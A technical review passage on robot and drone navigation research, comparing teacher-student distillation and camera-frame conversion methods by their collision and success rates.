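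Memory helps when the missing information was visible earlier. The student in *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) receives a history of observations, from which it can infer hidden quantities that its teacher receives directly. At the junction, a student with memory could look left, then right, and remember what it saw, but copying the teacher doesn't teach it to look. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) addresses this problem of how a student learns to gather information before acting. An and colleagues leave open whether memory could replace their restrictions on the teacher. They note that the student trained by the unrestricted teacher rarely had the necessary objects in view, so it would have had little to remember.

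Students may also fail to learn avoidance because examples of it are rare. If a robot swerves in only 1% of its training examples, a student that never swerves still matches the teacher in the other 99%. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) therefore weights moments when the teacher moves away from an obstacle more heavily, and gives the student a memory. *PILOT* (2026), a method for drones, adds a separate penalty for planned paths that come too close to obstacles, so that avoidance doesn't depend on imitation alone.

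### Does avoidance survive as well as skill?

In two recent studies that allow a comparison, the students performed their tasks nearly as well as the teachers but broke safety rules or hit things noticeably more often.

The first, *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), is about driving. It changed a hand-written teacher in the CARLA simulator so that it no longer reacted to hazards the student's sensors couldn't detect, such as pedestrians behind the car. The new teacher also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain. On long routes, it scored 73 points out of 100, the same as the old one, but the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with no other changes to the student.

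Nguyen and colleagues then built a better student, with cameras, lidar and radar. On short routes it scored 95.2 points to the teacher's 96.8. The teacher completed 96.6% of these routes without an infraction and the student 86.8%, so the student failed to do so almost four times as often. On long routes, the student covered 91% of the distance and the teacher 93%, but the student scored 62 and the teacher 73. The score multiplies distance by a penalty for infractions, so most of the difference comes from infractions, which include running red lights and leaving the lane as well as collisions.

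In the second study, *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted collisions directly. They trained a network to correct the commands of other navigation policies. The teacher was a mathematical safety filter that used simulated positions and speeds. The student learned to reproduce its corrections from three recent camera pictures, the robot's speed and the proposed command. As in *EgoPush*, the researchers limited the teacher to what the student could observe, so it took a person into account only if they appeared in at least one of the three pictures. The table shows the percentage of simulated trials that ended in each outcome, averaged over three navigation policies and three locations.

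| Filter | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Hit something else | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| Teacher | 76.8 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| Student | 74.0 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 12.1 |

The student reached the goal almost as often as the teacher but had collisions in 13.9% of trials, compared with 8.5% for the teacher. It also ran out of time less often, which partly offset the extra collisions in the success rate. The student still prevented most of the collisions that occurred with no filter, so it learned much of the teacher's collision avoidance.

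The student's safety also depended on how cautious its teacher was. The teacher normally kept an extra margin in case a person changed speed or direction. When Yoo and colleagues removed this margin and trained a new student, it hit people in 15.3% of trials, up from 10.8%, while its success rate hardly changed.

On a real robot, 51 of 90 trials without the filter ended in a collision, compared with 19 of 90 with the student. The teacher couldn't be tested on the robot because it needs exact positions that only the simulator provides.

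A student can also be safer than its teacher if it has better sensors. In *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026), the teacher used a laser scanner that measures distances at a single height, and the student used depth estimated from camera images. On a real robot, the student succeeded in 80% of runs and the teacher in 37%, mostly because the teacher hit low obstacles that its laser missed. During training, the simulator gave obstacles special shapes that made up for this blind spot, so the teacher could demonstrate how to avoid low obstacles that it couldn't detect in reality.

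## Does converting every view to a common frame preserve obstacle avoidance?

Engineers can convert every camera's input to a common coordinate frame before the policy receives it, instead of training a new policy for each camera. A hatch two metres ahead of the robot is then always at (2, 0), whichever camera saw it. Two systems from 2026 kept collision rates low in simulation even though the cameras were in a different place in every test. Collisions became more common when the conversion was less accurate or the obstacles were unfamiliar. Both teams counted collisions separately from task success, but in training they penalised collisions through the reward and set no separate cost limit.

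### From a ceiling camera to the robot's own map

*Robot Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance from Randomly Positioned External Cameras* (Steinmetz, Bottega and colleagues, 2026) presents VINE, which steers a simulated wheeled robot using one or two cameras near the ceiling. The rooms are six metres wide and three to six metres deep, with boxes placed at random. Five times a second, the robot either drives forward or turns by 10°. An episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or hits something, or after 50 seconds.

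VINE works in three steps.

1. A neural network turns the camera's picture into a map of the room from above. The map has 64 × 64 cells, each about nine centimetres wide, and gives the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. The network learned from 80,000 simulated snapshots for which the researchers had the correct map.
2. A fixed formula shifts and rotates the map into the robot's own frame, using the robot's position and heading. Anything beyond the edge of the map counts as occupied.
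3. A policy trained with PPO receives the rotated map, the robot's speed, and the direction and distance of the goal, and chooses a move.

The same picture can correspond to different maps, depending on where the camera is. The map network therefore also receives 14 numbers, which give the camera's position (three), its orientation (nine) and the size of the room (two). It uses them to adjust its own intermediate results:

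F′ = γ(c) F + β(c)

Here F is the output of one of the network's layers, c is the list of 14 numbers, and γ and β are functions that the network learns. The network can therefore process an edge in the picture differently depending on whether the camera is on the left or right of the room.

The researchers measured the map's accuracy by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true obstacles by the total area covered by either, so a perfect map scores 1. VINE's maps scored 0.909 with one camera. Training the network without the 14 numbers lowered the score to 0.592 and turned the predicted obstacles into vague blobs.

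The researchers also tried replacing the policy in the third step with A\*, a standard planning algorithm that finds the shortest path on the unrotated map and needs no training. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in each outcome.

| Input and controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camera, PPO | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Camera on the robot, PPO | 83.9 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
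| Fixed outside camera, PPO | 24.7 | 64.8 | 10.5 |
| VINE with one camera, PPO | 92.3 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| VINE with two cameras, PPO | 93.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| VINE with one camera, A\* | 94.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| VINE with two cameras, A\* | 95.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| True map, A\* | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

VINE reached the goal more often than the policy with a camera on the robot, but it wasn't clearly safer. Most of the improvement came from fewer timeouts. VINE's collision rate was only 2.6 percentage points lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the onboard policy's rate extends 6.3 points either way. VINE's camera covers most of the room, while the onboard policy can't see behind the robot and has no memory. This difference in coverage could explain VINE's advantage.

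### Why did the unconverted outside view fail?

The policy with a fixed outside camera reached the goal no more often than the policy with no camera, even though it also received the robot's position and heading. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between an image of the room and actions defined relative to the robot, which they consider too complex to learn from reward alone. The agents in CRAX also did worst with the outside camera, but neither result isolates the effect of the frame.

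Another possible explanation is that the policies trained too little. Each trained for 20 million steps, whereas an earlier system with onboard sensors took 2.5 billion to become nearly perfect at reaching goals. In a follow-up, Steinmetz, Druon and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Robots from Unknown and Uncalibrated Exocentric Cameras via Map Estimation*, extended the training to 50 million steps, and the success rate stayed at about 25%. A slight shortage of training is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a large one still could, since 50 million steps is only 2% of 2.5 billion.

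The training settings may also have favoured the onboard camera. The researchers tuned the learning settings and reward weights with that camera, then used them for every other policy. The reward was 100 points for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision, plus smaller amounts for progress and time. With these weights, the policy with no camera earned about 18 points per episode from successes and collisions alone, while a robot that stood still earned none. Training could therefore lead a policy to ignore images that are hard to interpret and drive at the goal without them. A heavier collision penalty might have prevented this, but the researchers didn't report trying one.

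The outside-camera policy's collision rate is also uncertain. It was 64.8%, with a 95% interval of ±38.5 points, because there were only three training runs and they failed in different ways. The published figures imply that one run timed out in roughly a quarter of its episodes and the others rarely did. In the follow-up, the collision rate was 69.6%, ±15.6 points. The low success rate is much more certain, with an interval of about ±2 or 3 points in both papers.

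VINE also changed more than the frame. Its map network started from a network trained on photographs and learned from correct answers, while the outside-camera policy learned everything from reward. A cleaner test would give a PPO policy the true map in room coordinates and the robot's position and heading. If the policy still crashed, the frame would be the likely cause. *A Transferability Metric Using Scene Similarity and Local Map Observation* (2023) describes a similar comparison. Policies with a local map that combined the obstacles, goal and velocity did better in almost all test scenes than policies with an obstacle map that showed the robot's position. However, the second group received the goal and velocity as separate numbers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the frame either.

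The results with A\* show that the map doesn't have to be in the robot's frame. A\* plans in room coordinates, and a simple hand-programmed rule then converts the path into turns by comparing its direction with the robot's heading.

Research on robot arms gives more direct evidence about frames. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modified π0, a vision-language-action model that receives pictures from an outside camera but outputs movements in the frame of the robot's base. Their version outputs movements in the camera's frame, estimates the camera's orientation from the picture, and uses a formula to rotate the movements into the base's frame. In simulation, this raised the success rate at unseen viewpoints from 33.2% to 51.4%. Using the camera's true orientation instead of the estimate raised it to 52.3%.

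Giving a policy the camera's pose doesn't seem to work as well as having it act in the camera's frame. In *Observer-Actor* (2025), policies that received the pose but acted in the robot's frame succeeded in one of ten attempts with a mug and none of ten with a hammer. Policies that acted in the camera's frame succeeded in six with the mug and four with the hammer.

So a mismatch of frames seems to make learning harder, though these experiments measured task success, not collisions. Unfamiliar images can also reduce success, even when the formula is exact. When Li and colleagues spaced the training viewpoints 45° apart instead of 15°, success with the true camera orientation fell from 52.3% to 26.3%.

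A policy can also learn to use outside cameras without an explicit conversion. *InfraVLA* (Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues, 2026) added four ceiling cameras to a navigation policy that already used a camera on the robot. The policy learned by imitation to find objects in a simulated warehouse, where only the ceiling cameras could see the objects from the start. It never received the cameras' positions. At first the extra cameras raised the success rate only from 34% to 36%. It rose to 100% once half the training examples came from moments when the right route depended on the ceiling views or the instruction.

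This suggests that the policy could learn the relationship between the views once ignoring the ceiling cameras made it perform worse. But the ceiling cameras never moved, and the robot could still use its own camera to avoid the shelves, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can learn to avoid obstacles from outside cameras alone.

### A sphere around a drone

The second system is for drones with depth cameras, which measure the distance to whatever each pixel shows. In *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, Rehberg and Alexis (2026) trained one policy for many camera layouts. In every training episode, a simulated drone had one to four cameras with random positions, angles and lenses.

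The conversion uses the lens and the measured distance to calculate each pixel's position relative to the camera, p_camera. It then converts this to a position relative to the drone's body with the usual rotation and shift:

p_body = R p_camera + t

R and t are the camera's orientation and position on the drone. Suppose a camera is mounted ten centimetres to the left of the drone's centre, faces left, and measures an obstacle two metres straight ahead. In coordinates that run forward, left and up, the formula turns (2, 0, 0) into (0, 2.1, 0), so the obstacle is 2.1 metres to the left of the drone's centre.

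The last step turns p_body = (x, y, z) into a distance and two angles:

r = √(x² + y² + z²), azimuth = atan2(y, x), elevation = arcsin(z/r)

The system plots these distances on a grid covering the whole sphere around the drone, with 90 cells around and 45 from bottom to top. Each cell covers about 4°, or 15 centimetres at a distance of 2.1 metres. If several points fall into one cell, the system keeps only the nearest, so a thin branch in front of a wall doesn't disappear. An obstacle would fall into the same cell whichever camera saw it, apart from measurement errors.

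The researchers tested the policy in rooms with 37 randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the results as percentages for each number of cameras. The policy had never trained with more than four cameras.

| Cameras | Crashed | Reached the goal | Sphere covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 78 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 87 | 22 |
| 3 | 6 | 91 | 31 |
| 4 | 4 | 94 | 38 |
| 5 | 3 | 95 | 46 |
| 6 | 4 | 94 | 50 |
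| 7 | 3 | 94 | 55 |

The policy's input has the same format with one camera or seven, so the policy can use extra cameras without retraining. But conversion can't supply information that no camera captured. The drone crashed about four times as often with one camera as with seven.

To test whether this flexibility reduces safety, the researchers trained eight specialist policies, each for a single camera layout. These used the same conversion and crashed in 3% of episodes, compared with 5% for the general policy on the same layouts. In six single-camera layouts, the general policy and specialists based on an earlier design for single-camera drones both crashed in 8% of episodes. A team that never changes its cameras might therefore be slightly safer with a specialist, but the specialists weren't tested on other layouts, where the general policy should do better.

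### Unseen space and empty space

One camera covers only about an eighth of the sphere around a drone, so the policy must distinguish empty directions from those that no camera covers. Rehberg and Alexis gave it a second grid, with a 1 in each cell that contains a measurement and a 0 in the rest. During training, they also rewarded the policy for moving in directions that a camera covered, and they trained the network to reconstruct both grids from its own compressed summary of them.

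The table shows the effect of removing these parts, averaged over layouts with one to four cameras. The reward for moving into observed space stayed the same throughout.

| Version | Crashed | Reached the goal | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| No reconstruction | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| No reconstruction and no grid of unseen directions | 12% | 76% | 12% |

Adding the grid without the reconstruction reduced crashes from 12% to 10%, but it doubled the share of flights that ran out of time. The policy may have learned to hesitate at unseen space without learning how to look around. It needed both the grid and the reconstruction to become safer while also reaching the goal more often.

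The grid also lets the policy respond when a camera fails. When the researchers switched off one camera mid-flight in simulation, drones that started with two, three or four cameras crashed in 15%, 10% and 5% of episodes. These rates are close to the 13%, 9% and 6% for drones that had one, two or three cameras throughout, so the loss of coverage seems to have mattered more than the interruption.

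The same policy flew a real drone along a cluttered corridor and through a forest without further training. When its only active camera faced away from the goal, the drone turned on the spot before moving forward. In another flight, the researchers switched from one camera to another facing the opposite way, and the drone stopped, turned by about 180° and continued. The drone evidently remained cautious when its viewpoint changed during the task. However, Rehberg and Alexis describe individual flights and give no crash rate.

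Nothing forces the drone to stay in observed space, so this caution is a learned safety constraint. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (Jacquet, Harms and Alexis, 2025) instead uses a controller that plans movements only inside the region the sensor can see. Rehberg and Alexis note that this controller's reported crash rate was six percentage points lower than theirs, with a similar success rate, and suggest that the explicit limit is the reason. The two systems flew in similar but not identical environments, so the comparison is rough.

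VINE has no equivalent of the second grid. It gives each cell a probability of containing an obstacle, and Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that one obstacle can hide another from the camera. If a table hides the hatch, the network's probabilities for the cells beside the hatch are only guesses. A map could instead label each cell as occupied, known to be free or unknown, as *OA-MPPI* (2026) does for drones. The controller also has to respond to that uncertainty. In *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025), a controller that didn't account for it often turned early into unobserved areas and hit hidden obstacles, while one that did made wider turns.

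### When the conversion is wrong

Conversion means the policy doesn't have to learn the geometry, but the system then depends on measurements of the camera, and sometimes of the robot too. In the earlier example, lowering the front camera from 30 to 20 centimetres made a hatch two metres away seem three metres away.

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CanonNav*, avoid this by measuring distances in multiples of the camera's height h. Their system first converts the picture to that of a standard camera that points straight ahead. A point on the floor at distance d is then

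d/h = f/v

camera heights away, where v is the number of pixels below the middle and f is the focal length, 320 pixels in the example. With the lowered camera, the edge of the hatch is 32 pixels below the middle. That makes it ten camera heights away, and ten times 20 centimetres is the correct two metres. But if nobody tells the system that the camera is lower, it multiplies by 30 centimetres and gets three metres again. The offset that CARE needs for each robot creates a similar risk.

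Small errors in camera calibration may do little harm. When Rehberg and Alexis gave their system wrong camera parameters, the drone performed as well as before with errors of up to 9° in a camera's horizontal direction, about 7° in its tilt up or down, and 13.5° in its rotation around its own axis. It also tolerated position errors of up to four centimetres horizontally and two vertically. These figures are converted from the paper's percentages of the range used in training. In *OmniSpace* (2026), a driving model that relies on calibrated cameras, errors of up to 10° and ten centimetres raised the collision rate only from 0.19% to 0.22%.

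VINE's map network tolerated even larger errors in the reported camera pose. It was trained with errors of about 7.5 centimetres in each direction and 5° in angle. At four times that level, the accuracy of its maps fell only from 0.912 to 0.873. Its learned conversion also did better than three methods that used geometric formulas to project obstacles onto the floor. The best of these scored 0.796 with one camera and exact measurements, and 0.525 when the camera's pose contained errors and its zoom was only roughly known.

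However, VINE failed when the camera was well outside its training range. In training, the camera was at most two metres from the centre of the room along its six-metre width. Accuracy was still 0.88 at 2.5 metres but only 0.48 at three metres, which is at the side wall, where a technician could easily put a camera. A box one metre square shown 35 centimetres from its true position would also score about 0.48. Steinmetz and colleagues didn't measure collisions when the camera was at the wall.

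They also describe adding errors to the camera's pose but not to the robot's position and heading. The formula that rotates the map depends on both, so an error in either would displace the obstacles on the rotated map.

Map accuracy isn't a reliable guide to safety either. The researchers replaced the boxes with realistic furniture and retrained the map network, but kept the policy trained among boxes. With two cameras and familiar types of furniture in new layouts, the robot collided in 5.2% of episodes, compared with 3.0% among the boxes, so the policy kept most of its avoidance skill when the map network changed. With 13 pieces of furniture absent from the map network's training data, the robot collided in 17.7% of episodes, although map accuracy fell only from 0.840 to 0.807. The researchers suggest that obstacles of unfamiliar sizes caused some of the policy's mistakes. The test used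 only four rooms, so the exact rate may depend heavily on their layout.

VINE has not been tested on a real robot, but ROMUX, its successor from a follow-up paper by Steinmetz and colleagues, has. ROMUX draws the map directly in the robot's frame and doesn't need the camera's pose, the robot's pose or the size of the room. The robot carries two coloured markers that show where it is and which way it faces. With one camera in simulation, ROMUX collided in 9.9% of episodes, compared with VINE's 3.4% in what appears to be the same test, so removing the need for those measurements seems to have made the robot less safe. With the true map, a PPO policy still collided in 2.3% of episodes, so map errors probably caused most but not all of ROMUX's collisions.

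ROMUX then ran 100 trials on a real robot in a room four metres square, with ten camera positions and ten arrangements of obstacles. The robot reached its goal in 81 trials, collided in eight and ran out of time in 11. Successes ranged from seven to nine out of ten across camera positions and from two to ten out of ten across obstacle arrangements, so the arrangement evidently mattered more than the camera position. In some failures, a tall box hid the robot from the camera, which made the map useless until the robot reappeared.

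### Conversion or practice with many cameras

Engineers can also skip conversion and rely on domain randomisation, varying the camera during training. *The One RING* (2024) does this with a million random combinations of robot bodies and cameras. Kim, Hwang and colleagues object that such training prepares a policy only for the kinds of variation included in the training. VINE's failure at the side wall shows that a learned conversion can have the same weakness.

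VINE and the drone system both combine conversion with randomisation, and their ablations don't show which matters more. When Steinmetz and colleagues switched off the random changes in zoom, reported camera pose, image noise and colour, final map accuracy fell from 0.909 to 0.570. Removing the camera's pose from the input lowered accuracy about as much. The camera's position still varied in both cases, and the researchers measured map accuracy, not collisions. Rehberg and Alexis removed the grid of unseen directions but not the projection, so they didn't test randomisation alone.

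*CanonNav* comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers trained versions of its policy with and without conversion, using recordings from several robots with different cameras. Some versions also had extra training that penalised paths close to obstacles and taught the policy which nearby area to head for. The researchers tested each version in two simulated environments with 18 camera set-ups. The table gives collisions per 100 metres, with the success rate in brackets.

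| Training | City | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.99 (62.6%) | 4.76 (67.0%) |
| Imitation and conversion | 2.52 (65.6%) | 4.62 (70.0%) |
| Imitation and extra training | 1.66 (77.1%) | 4.04 (75.2%) |
| All three | 0.89 (86.4%) | 2.37 (85.5%) |

Conversion reduced collisions by 16% in the city and 3% in the hospital without the extra training, and by 46% and 41% with it. Recordings of careful driving rarely show explicitly what to avoid, so viewing them in a common frame may not help much. Once the policy has a penalty to learn from, a common frame makes the penalty for a given distance the same for every camera.
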